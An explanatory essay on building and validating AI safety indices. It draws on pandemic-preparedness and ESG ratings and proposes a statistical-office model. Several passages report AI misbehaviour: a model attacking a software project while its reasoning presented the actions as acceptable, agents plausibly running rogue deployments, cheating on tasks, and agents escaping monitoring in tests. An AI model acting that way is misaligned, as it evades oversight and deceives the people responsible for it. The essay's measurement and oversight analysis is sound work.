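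Auditors can check whether a published score matches the underlying records. For an AI index, they could rescore a random sample of test runs and ask for a list of every variant tested. They would also need records of what the model did, not just its reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 presented its actions as acceptable in its reasoning during one incident, and Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged them.

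Penalties for misreporting work only if someone is likely to detect it. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

If auditors catch one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. If regulators penalize companies for the incidents they disclose, companies will have less reason to look for incidents, and the reported count may fall even if the true number doesn't. Penalties for hiding or falsifying results don't have this effect.

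### When a response is the point

Publishers of safety indices want companies to respond to their grades. If a developer lets outside experts test its models only to get a better grade, and then fixes a dangerous flaw the experts find, people are safer whatever the motive. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index led companies to publish new information.

Trying to improve a score is most valuable when the indicator measures something that reduces risk by itself, such as protection for whistleblowers or a rule that stops the release of a model after a failed test, and less valuable when the indicator is only a sign of safety. A company can add detail to its safety plan without changing how it makes decisions, and a model can learn to refuse the exact requests in a benchmark but still answer similar ones. Defences against gaming that discourage every attempt to improve a score would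 also discourage the useful ones.

A publisher can keep some tests out of the index to check whether companies are making their models safer or only raising their scores on the published tests. If companies' scores on the published jailbreak tests rise by 12 points in a year, while their scores on unpublished tests of the same difficulty rise by 3, most of the gain is probably specific to the published tests. If both rise by about 12 points, companies have responded to the index by making their models harder to jailbreak, at least under test conditions.

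## Testing an index against outcomes and against other indices

The two main tests of a finished index are whether units with better scores later have better outcomes (predictive validity) and whether independent indices of the same thing give similar results (convergent validity). Both tests can mislead, as a well-known index of countries' readiness for epidemics shows.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

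The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. COVID-19 began to spread at about the same time, so researchers could compare the scores with how countries fared in the pandemic.

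Early results looked bad for the index. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of +0.31 between countries' index scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million people, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. The correlation was +0.37 for scores from the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization assessment of similar abilities. The two sets of preparedness scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows that two indices can correlate strongly even when neither predicts the outcome.

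Haider and colleagues also found that flight connections with China were much better than preparedness scores at explaining how quickly countries detected their first case. In a model of deaths up to July 2020 that included other country characteristics, the index had no clear relationship with deaths, but each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths.

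In April 2020, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* argued that the United States' top rank did not mean it was adequately prepared. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. This is a fair defence of the individual indicators but also a criticism of the total, in which strengths such as good laboratories offset these weaknesses.

The death counts were misleading too. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they test more people and record more of their COVID-19 deaths. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute much of why high-scoring countries seemed to fare worse to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in those countries.

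The date of the test mattered as well. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 20 European countries, which are close together and have roughly similar age structures. The correlation between their 2019 scores and their COVID-19 death rates changed sign as the pandemic went on:

| Deaths counted up to | Correlation with index score |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
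| Mid-2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

In July 2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 countries because the virus had hit others first, but a year later they had some of the highest.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. Some of them worked at NTI. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths from any cause above what would be normal, which don't depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. They then calculated a ratio for each country:

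mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

Before correcting for age, the correlation between index scores and excess mortality was +0.11. After the correction, it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. With income held constant, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio of actual to expected excess deaths (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). For example, a country with 60,000 excess deaths where 80,000 were expected has a ratio of 0.75.

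Another study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows the effect of each correction separately. These are the changes in death rates that went with a 10% higher index score, 300 days after a country's first case and with income held constant:

| Death rate used | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| As reported | +9% |
| Corrected for missing deaths | −1% |
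| Corrected for missing deaths and age | −10% |

Only the last of these is distinguishable from zero, and only just.

These results only partly support the index. Ledesma and colleagues took their excess deaths from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. They note that those estimates rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which is a reason to trust them less. But many countries have poor death records, so every global estimate depends heavily on modelling, and whether the index tracks excess deaths depends on which model is right.

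It is also unclear whether the index adds anything to simpler measures. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, income per person predicted excess mortality about as well as the index (correlations of −0.71 and −0.69). In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was mostly no longer significant. Smaller groups make any relationship harder to detect, but the result suggests the index partly reflects how rich and well-run a country is.

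All these studies compare countries with one another. They don't test whether a country that raises its score loses fewer lives in the next epidemic, which someone reading the index as a trend would want to know.

### Why company ratings disagree

Investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record to choose sustainable investments. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, whereas ESG agencies don't share a definition of what they are rating.

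Berg and colleagues wanted to know where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then split the difference between any two ratings into three parts:

difference = scope + measurement + weights

Scope is the part of the difference between two agencies' ratings that comes from categories only one of them covers. Measurement is the part that remains when the same weights are applied to both agencies' scores in the categories they share. The rest of the difference is due to the agencies' weights.

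| Source of disagreement | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | Only one agency considers lobbying | 38% |
| Weights | Both consider labour practices, but one gives them more weight | 6% |

The small share for weights is surprising because the agencies' priorities differ a lot. For example, two of them had no category in common among their top three. Agreeing on weights would have removed very little of the agencies' disagreement, even though people who argue about an index usually argue about its weights.

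Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category was more likely to score it highly in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could have the same bias, since a reviewer may grade a company in several domains. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades, or tied for them, in all six domains. They may be better in every domain, but reviewers' general impressions of the companies could produce the same pattern. The institute could check by giving each domain to different reviewers.

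Ratings that disagree can still contain useful information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found some in noisy ESG scores, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

### Do the AI indices agree?

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index came out at about the same time and have seven companies in common:

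| Company | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 35 |
| Google | 2.08 | 41 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 14 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 26 |

The rank correlation between the safety and transparency scores is 0.71, or 0.79 with the institute's July 2026 scores, which add Mistral. Both are high, but with only seven companies, a random order would give at least 0.71 nearly 5% of the time. The agreement also comes entirely from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other four in the table, the correlation is −0.4, mainly because xAI had the best safety score of the four and the worst transparency score. These four show no sign of agreement, though they are too few to show real disagreement.

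The other indices overlap even less. SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, but only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published one. Both organisations put Anthropic first, but two random rankings of five companies would agree on first place one time in five, and would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index ranks models, so a company's position depends on which of its models one picks. At launch, Anthropic's newest model ranked first and Google's ranked ninth. The Future of Life Institute's grades also put Anthropic above Google, but a match on only two companies is very weak evidence that the indices agree.

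Agreement also means less when indices share evidence. Suppose two indices each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, and the separate parts are unrelated and equally variable:

correlation = variance of the shared part / total variance

If half of the variance in each of two indices comes from a part they share, their correlation is 0.5, even if all the evidence is worthless. The average correlation between ESG ratings is close to 0.5.

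The indicators and evidence that the Future of Life Institute takes from SaferAI affect a sixth of its total. The institute's nine indicators for current harms include one based on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks and two based on results from HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford. If reviewers weighted all nine equally, the Center's benchmarks would make up about 2% of the total (1/6 × 1/9), too little to cause much agreement by themselves.

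Disclosure probably matters more. The transparency index, which the Stanford centre behind HELM helps produce, scores disclosure directly. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice in the evidence it uses. A company that publishes a lot and answers questionnaires can therefore do well in both indices, whether or not its models are safer.

Low agreement between indices would be just as hard to interpret. If the Center for AI Safety and SaferAI ranked companies differently, both could still be right, since they measure different things. A better test would compare two indices of the same property, such as resistance to jailbreaks, from publishers that use different attacks and don't share data.

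### Testing an AI index against later incidents

The Future of Life Institute's description of its method doesn't mention comparing earlier grades with later incidents. Such a test would be partly circular for the July 2026 edition, because companies' incident records are now one of the indicators. A company with many incidents would get a lower grade, and if it went on having them, the index would appear to have predicted them. SaferAI's scores don't have this problem, because Stelling and colleagues graded only written commitments, so a predictive test could show whether better frameworks lead to fewer incidents.

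The difficulties of the COVID-19 studies have close counterparts in AI:

| Problem with COVID-19 | Counterpart in AI | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared countries recorded more of their deaths | Careful companies find and disclose more incidents | Outsiders who search every company's logs equally hard |
| High-scoring countries had older populations | High-scoring companies may have more users and more capable agents | Incident rates for similar kinds of use |
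| Outbreaks came at different times | Companies release risky new models at different times | A follow-up period chosen in advance |
| Income predicted deaths about as well | A company's size or its models' capability may predict incidents | A comparison with these simpler predictors |

Suppose one company's agents cause a serious incident once in every 10 million hours of work, and another company's agents cause four in the same time. The first company's agents work 100 million hours a year, and it discloses 80% of its incidents. The second company's agents work 20 million hours a year, and it discloses 10%. In a year, the first company will have 10 incidents and disclose 8, while the second will have 8 and disclose about one. By either count, an index that correctly ranked the first company as safer would seem to have the order backwards, as the Global Health Security Index seemed to in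 2020.

The test would also need many more companies. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r at the usual 5% level:

companies needed ≈ 3 + (2.8/z)², where z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Detecting a correlation as strong as the 0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found takes about 50 companies. With the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, only a correlation stronger than about 0.67 would be distinguishable from chance. Adding years of data helps less than it seems to, because the same companies tend to score well every year.

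Researchers could get more data by testing individual indicators on models instead of whole indices on companies. For example, they could check whether models that resist jailbreaks in tests also have fewer successful jailbreaks per million real conversations. To test whether the indicator tracks change over time, they would have to see if the real jailbreak rate falls after a developer's test score improves.

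### One serious incident at a top-ranked company

Anthropic got the highest score in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. That edition used evidence from before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that month, so the attack does not necessarily mean that the index failed.

A high rank means at most that serious incidents are less likely. Suppose the top-ranked company has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year if the index works, and a 30% chance if its scores have nothing to do with safety. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the index works should drop to 40% after an incident (0.2/(0.2 + 0.3)), but rise only to about 53% after a year without one (0.8/(0.8 + 0.7)).

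Incomplete disclosure can weaken even this evidence. If the index works and the top company discloses 90% of its serious incidents, the chance that the public hears of one is 18%. If the index doesn't work and the company discloses only 60%, the chance is also 18%. News of an incident is then no evidence for or against the index.

The United States is a similar case. It ranked first for preparedness, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied had a lower mortality ratio. Across all 183 countries, those with higher scores still tended to have lower ratios, but the correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries, so even a top-ranked country can have a high ratio.

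A single incident can still show that a particular grade was wrong. If reviewers gave a company credit for monitoring its agents and an investigation finds that nobody was monitoring them, the reviewers should lower that grade, whatever happens at the other companies.

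## A defensible measure, built step by step

A measure of AI safety could be one index, a set of separate results, or a mix of the two. Economists have argued over the same choice since the UN Development Programme created the Human Development Index.

### One number or a dashboard

In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked his friend Amartya Sen to help design the index, which Haq wanted to be a single number. Sen objected that this would be "very vulgar", he told F&D (2004), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Haq answered that he wanted something just as vulgar as gross national product (GNP), only better.

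In UNDP's 1999 development report, Sen explained why Haq wanted a single index. Haq expected people to look respectfully at tables of social statistics but go back to GNP whenever they needed a summary, because it was convenient. He thought only another single number could compete with it. Sen came to believe that Haq "got this exactly right", because the index drew readers into the detailed tables. Similarly, people who find no summary of AI safety will probably use whatever figure is at hand, such as the number of recorded incidents.

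*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) argues against most composite indices. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but economic theory constrains its weights, which are market prices. In what Ravallion calls a mashup index, only the available data limit the producer's choice of components and weights. The World Bank used an index with a heavy weight on governance to divide cheap loans among 77 countries. Ravallion calculated that, compared with equal weights, this raised the loans of 16 countries by at least 20% and cut those of 15 others by at least 20%, although the two versions of the index were highly correlated. Ravallion adds that governments have to break an index into its components anyway, because they act on the components.

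Most AI safety indices are mashups in this sense. A sum of expected harms would not be a mashup, because probability and severity would take the place of prices. However, it could include only risks for which somebody can estimate both.

A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported to the French government in 2009 on how to measure economic performance and social progress. According to INSEE, France's statistical office, the commission saw some use in composites but put much more emphasis on the many dimensions of well-being. It offered guidelines for building a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side, rather than a finished dashboard. Sen therefore supported both a single number and a dashboard, which is consistent if the number serves mainly to lead people to the other indicators.

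A dashboard has its own weakness because readers can pick the result they like. The UK AI Security Institute warns that progress on safeguards can look rapid or "very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. The British government's announcement of the institute's trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that every system tested was still vulnerable but said that "huge strides are being made". A critic could have given the opposite impression by quoting the same report on models' growing ability to copy themselves. A publisher can't prevent this, but it can decide in advance which results appear in the summary and always report them together.

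### Four ways to avoid a total

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out in December 2025, keeps capabilities and safeguards on separate lines. Here is one series of each kind:

| Series | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: cyber tasks at apprentice level that the best models complete | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Safeguards: expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

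A universal jailbreak is one that works for many different harmful requests. In the two series, models became more dangerous in one respect and better protected in another, and the institute doesn't offset one against the other. The capability series is stronger evidence because it follows the best model so far over nearly two years, while the safeguard series covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Neither series can substitute for the other, since the institute found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

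A later update, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, shows what it takes to maintain such a trend line. In February 2026 the institute cut its estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete from 8 months to 4.7, which means 5.9-fold growth a year instead of 2.8-fold. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. To keep results comparable, the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, although this understates what the newest models can do. Even with that limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the full extent of its abilities.

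Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers nine risk areas, four of them catastrophic. Three reports from November 2026 include these failure rates:

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards | Biological weapons safeguards | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra has the lowest rate in every column and Neon the highest, so readers can rank the models on these three without weighting the hazards. Such clear-cut rankings become rarer as the list of hazards grows. Gray Swan has 16 results for Astra but only 8 for Neon, so it can't check whether the ranking holds across all 16.

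In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as an intolerable threshold for each kind of risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger precautions. If it crosses the red line, the developer has to suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk. None of the 18 models evaluated crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

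Zones keep an average from hiding a serious failure. Suppose green counts as 0, yellow as 1 and red as 2. A model with one red and six greens would average 0.29, and one with three yellows and four greens would average 0.43. The first would look safer, even though its development should stop. But a risk can double without changing zones, and the increase would not be visible.

Zones also show a trend only if the publisher keeps assigning them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's assessment with new models and harder scenarios. The overview table in the 2025 version gave a zone for nearly every test, but the 2026 table instead marks which tests are new or revised, so readers can't compare the two to see whether a risk has changed zones.

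METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an overall judgement in words. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on non-public information and the most capable internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed what the companies' own AI agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed despite safeguards.

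METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected one against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. This kind of assessment can show a trend, because METR can repeat it and report which conclusions no longer hold. However, readers must trust how METR weighs the evidence, much of which is confidential.

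### A worked example

A good measure can combine separate results, as in the trend report and the tracker, with limits, as in the zones, and a conclusion in words. All numbers in the following example are invented. A public body wants to know whether AI became safer for people in one country between Year 1 and Year 2.

Before collecting data, the body writes down the claim it will test: "Expected harm from dangerous health advice, accidents caused by AI agents, help with biological weapons and loss of control over agents was lower in Year 2 than in Year 1." It also states that the claim excludes other harms, such as fraud or job losses.

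The body then sets two limits. No more than 10% of expert attackers may get useful help with a biological weapon from any available model within 40 hours, and agents may escape their monitoring in no more than 0.5% of test runs. A year passes only if the whole 95% interval for each rate lies below its limit. If either rate fails, the body reports the failure first, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for it.

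These limits apply to test results because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. They are much weaker than the limit Stuart Russell wants. By the rule of three, even 50,000 runs without an escape would show only that the escape rate is below about 0.006%, or one in 17,000.

The body can estimate actual harm from health advice and agent accidents by auditing random samples of developers' logs, following up suspicious cases with hospitals and counting serious injuries. Because both sources lead to the same kind of harm, it can add the two injury counts without choosing weights.

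The basket stays fixed, so both years use the same tests and definitions and cover every available model above a set level of capability, including open-weight ones. The attackers have the same skill and 40 hours each, but they may use any jailbreak known at the time, because the claim is about the danger people faced. With 400 attackers, that takes 16,000 hours, or about nine people working full-time for a year.

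| Route | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries per million health conversations | 5 | 3 | −40% (−47% to −32%) |
| Serious injuries per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 | −50% (−58% to −40%) |
| Share of 400 attackers who get help with a biological weapon | 4% | 3% | −25% (−65% to +59%) |
| Share of 50,000 test runs in which an agent escapes monitoring | 0.2% | 0.3% | +50% (+16% to +93%) |

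The intervals follow from the number of events in each year, a and b:

interval for the ratio = ratio × e^(±1.96·√(1/a + 1/b))

Only 16 attackers succeeded in Year 1 and 12 in Year 2, so the fall could easily be chance. The counts for escapes are 100 and 150, so the rise is clear. These intervals cover only chance, not errors such as injuries the auditors missed. Even so, they are more than many indices offer. Ravallion cites an estimate that Georgia, which the World Bank ranked 18th for ease of doing business, could have ranked anywhere from 11th to 59th.

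Both years pass both limits. But Year 2 is not better on every risk, because agents escape more often. The body also has to report totals, since people used AI more:

| Route | Exposure in Year 1 | Exposure in Year 2 | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 100 million conversations | 150 million | −10% (500 to 450 injuries) |
| Agent accidents | 100 million agent-hours | 300 million | +50% (200 to 300 injuries) |
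| Biological weapons | 20 serious attempts | 20 | −25% |
| Loss of control | 100 million agent-hours | 300 million | +350% |

For the last two routes, the calculation assumes that expected harm rises in proportion to the test result and to exposure. That is a strong assumption. An agent may behave differently outside a test, and the security services would have only a rough estimate of the number of serious attempts at a biological weapon.

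Injuries rose from 700 in Year 1 to 750 in Year 2, a 7% increase that could be chance (−3% to +19%). To measure the change per use, the body holds exposure at its Year 1 level. At Year 2's rates, that exposure would have caused 300 injuries from health advice and 100 from agents. The total of 400 is 43% lower than Year 1's 700 (−49% to −37%).

Three changes are left to combine. For the same amount of use:

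change in expected harm = w₁·(−43%) + w₂·(−25%) + w₃·(+50%)

The weights for injuries, biological weapons and loss of control add up to 1. Each weight is the share of Year 1's expected harm that came from that source. Unlike points for importance, these shares have a meaning that experts can argue about. But nobody knows the true shares, so the body tries every combination of weights.

It can picture the combinations as points in a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one source. Year 2 is worse in a smaller triangle at the loss-of-control corner. Along one side, the break-even point lies 0.50/(0.50 + 0.43), or 54%, of the way from that corner towards injuries. Along the other side, it lies 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25), or 67%, of the way towards biological weapons. The area of the smaller triangle is the product of those fractions:

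share of weight sets in which Year 2 is worse = 0.54 × 0.67 = 36%

Year 2 is therefore better per use in 64% of weight sets. The same method applied to totals gives only 5%.

The 64% share is sensitive to both the estimated rise in escapes and the way risks are grouped. It would be 89% if the true rise in escapes was at the low end of its interval, and 46% if it was at the high end. Giving the two kinds of injury separate weights would raise the share from 64% to 81%, because more of the random weight would then fall on risks that improved. The body therefore has to choose the grouping before it sees the results.

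A more useful result is the weight at which the answer changes. If injuries and biological weapons equally share the weight not given to loss of control, Year 2 is better per use when loss of control accounted for less than about 40% of Year 1's expected harm, but better in total only when it accounted for less than about 2.5%. Someone who thinks nearly all the expected harm from AI comes from a possible catastrophe will therefore conclude that Year 2 was worse by either standard, even though 64% of weight sets favour it per use. The body could publish a tool that lets readers set the three weights themselves, as the OECD does on its Better Life Index website, which Ravallion praises.

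The results would justify this statement:

> For the same amount of use, AI caused 43% fewer serious injuries in Year 2 than in Year 1. But agents escaped monitoring in tests 50% more often, and we can't tell whether AI's help with biological weapons changed. Both years stayed within our limits. Because people used agents three times as much in Year 2, total expected harm rose unless loss of control was a very small part of the danger in Year 1.

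The statement would not justify claiming that AI became safer or that safety improved by some percentage. It is longer than a score but short enough for a news report, and it meets part of Haq's objection to tables because people can repeat it.

### Who should run it

National statistical offices have long dealt with governments that would prefer more favorable figures. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, the head of each office alone decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases. Offices announce release dates in advance, which makes it harder for a minister to delay bad news. They also give notice before a major change of method.

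The UK AI Security Institute has the technical skill to run the tests, but it belongs to a government department (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025) that also wants the AI industry to grow. A sensible division would let the institute and non-profits such as METR run the tests, while a statistical office sets the rules, combines the results and publishes them. The office's budget should be public and fixed for several years, so that neither developers nor ministers can threaten it after a bad result.

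The office also needs rules for revisions. American statisticians publish three estimates of each quarter's GDP as more data arrive, but they normally treat the consumer price index, before seasonal adjustment, as final. The office should revise injury counts on fixed dates, as with GDP, because some incidents come to light late. Test results should stay final unless somebody finds an error. Without such rules, revisions can undermine a whole series. Ravallion reports that an evaluation of the World Bank's Doing Business index found 2,200 changes to data posted in 2007, which moved 48 countries by ten places or more.

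AI evaluators already follow some of these practices. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, then published both the original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences. Gray Swan has a public changelog, an independence policy and a way to report errors.

Developers would have to supply much more than they publish now:

| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
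| Conversations and agent-hours by type of use, including use inside the company | Exposure |
| A random sample of logs, chosen by the auditors | Injury counts that don't depend on how hard each developer searches |
| Every known incident, with the dates on which it happened and came to light | Revisions for late discoveries |
| Models with the filters and monitoring that real users encounter | Tests of the system people actually use |
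| Working copies of older models for at least two years | Reruns when a test changes |

Voluntary cooperation would not be enough, because a developer could withdraw after a bad year. Many statistical offices can legally require businesses to answer, and in return they keep each business's answers confidential, even from tax inspectors and regulators. The same promise would make AI developers less afraid to look for incidents. But the office would have to make an exception and tell the regulator if it found that a company's model had crossed a limit, and developers should know that from the start. Users' conversations are also private, so auditors would have to work on the developer's premises and take away only counts.

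Open-weight models would leave the largest gap in the data, because their developers have no logs of what other people do with them. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which open-source models accounted for about a third of use in late 2025. The office could get some of the missing data from the companies that host these models and estimate the rest from surveys. Its exposure figures would be much less certain than in the example, which treated exposure as known.
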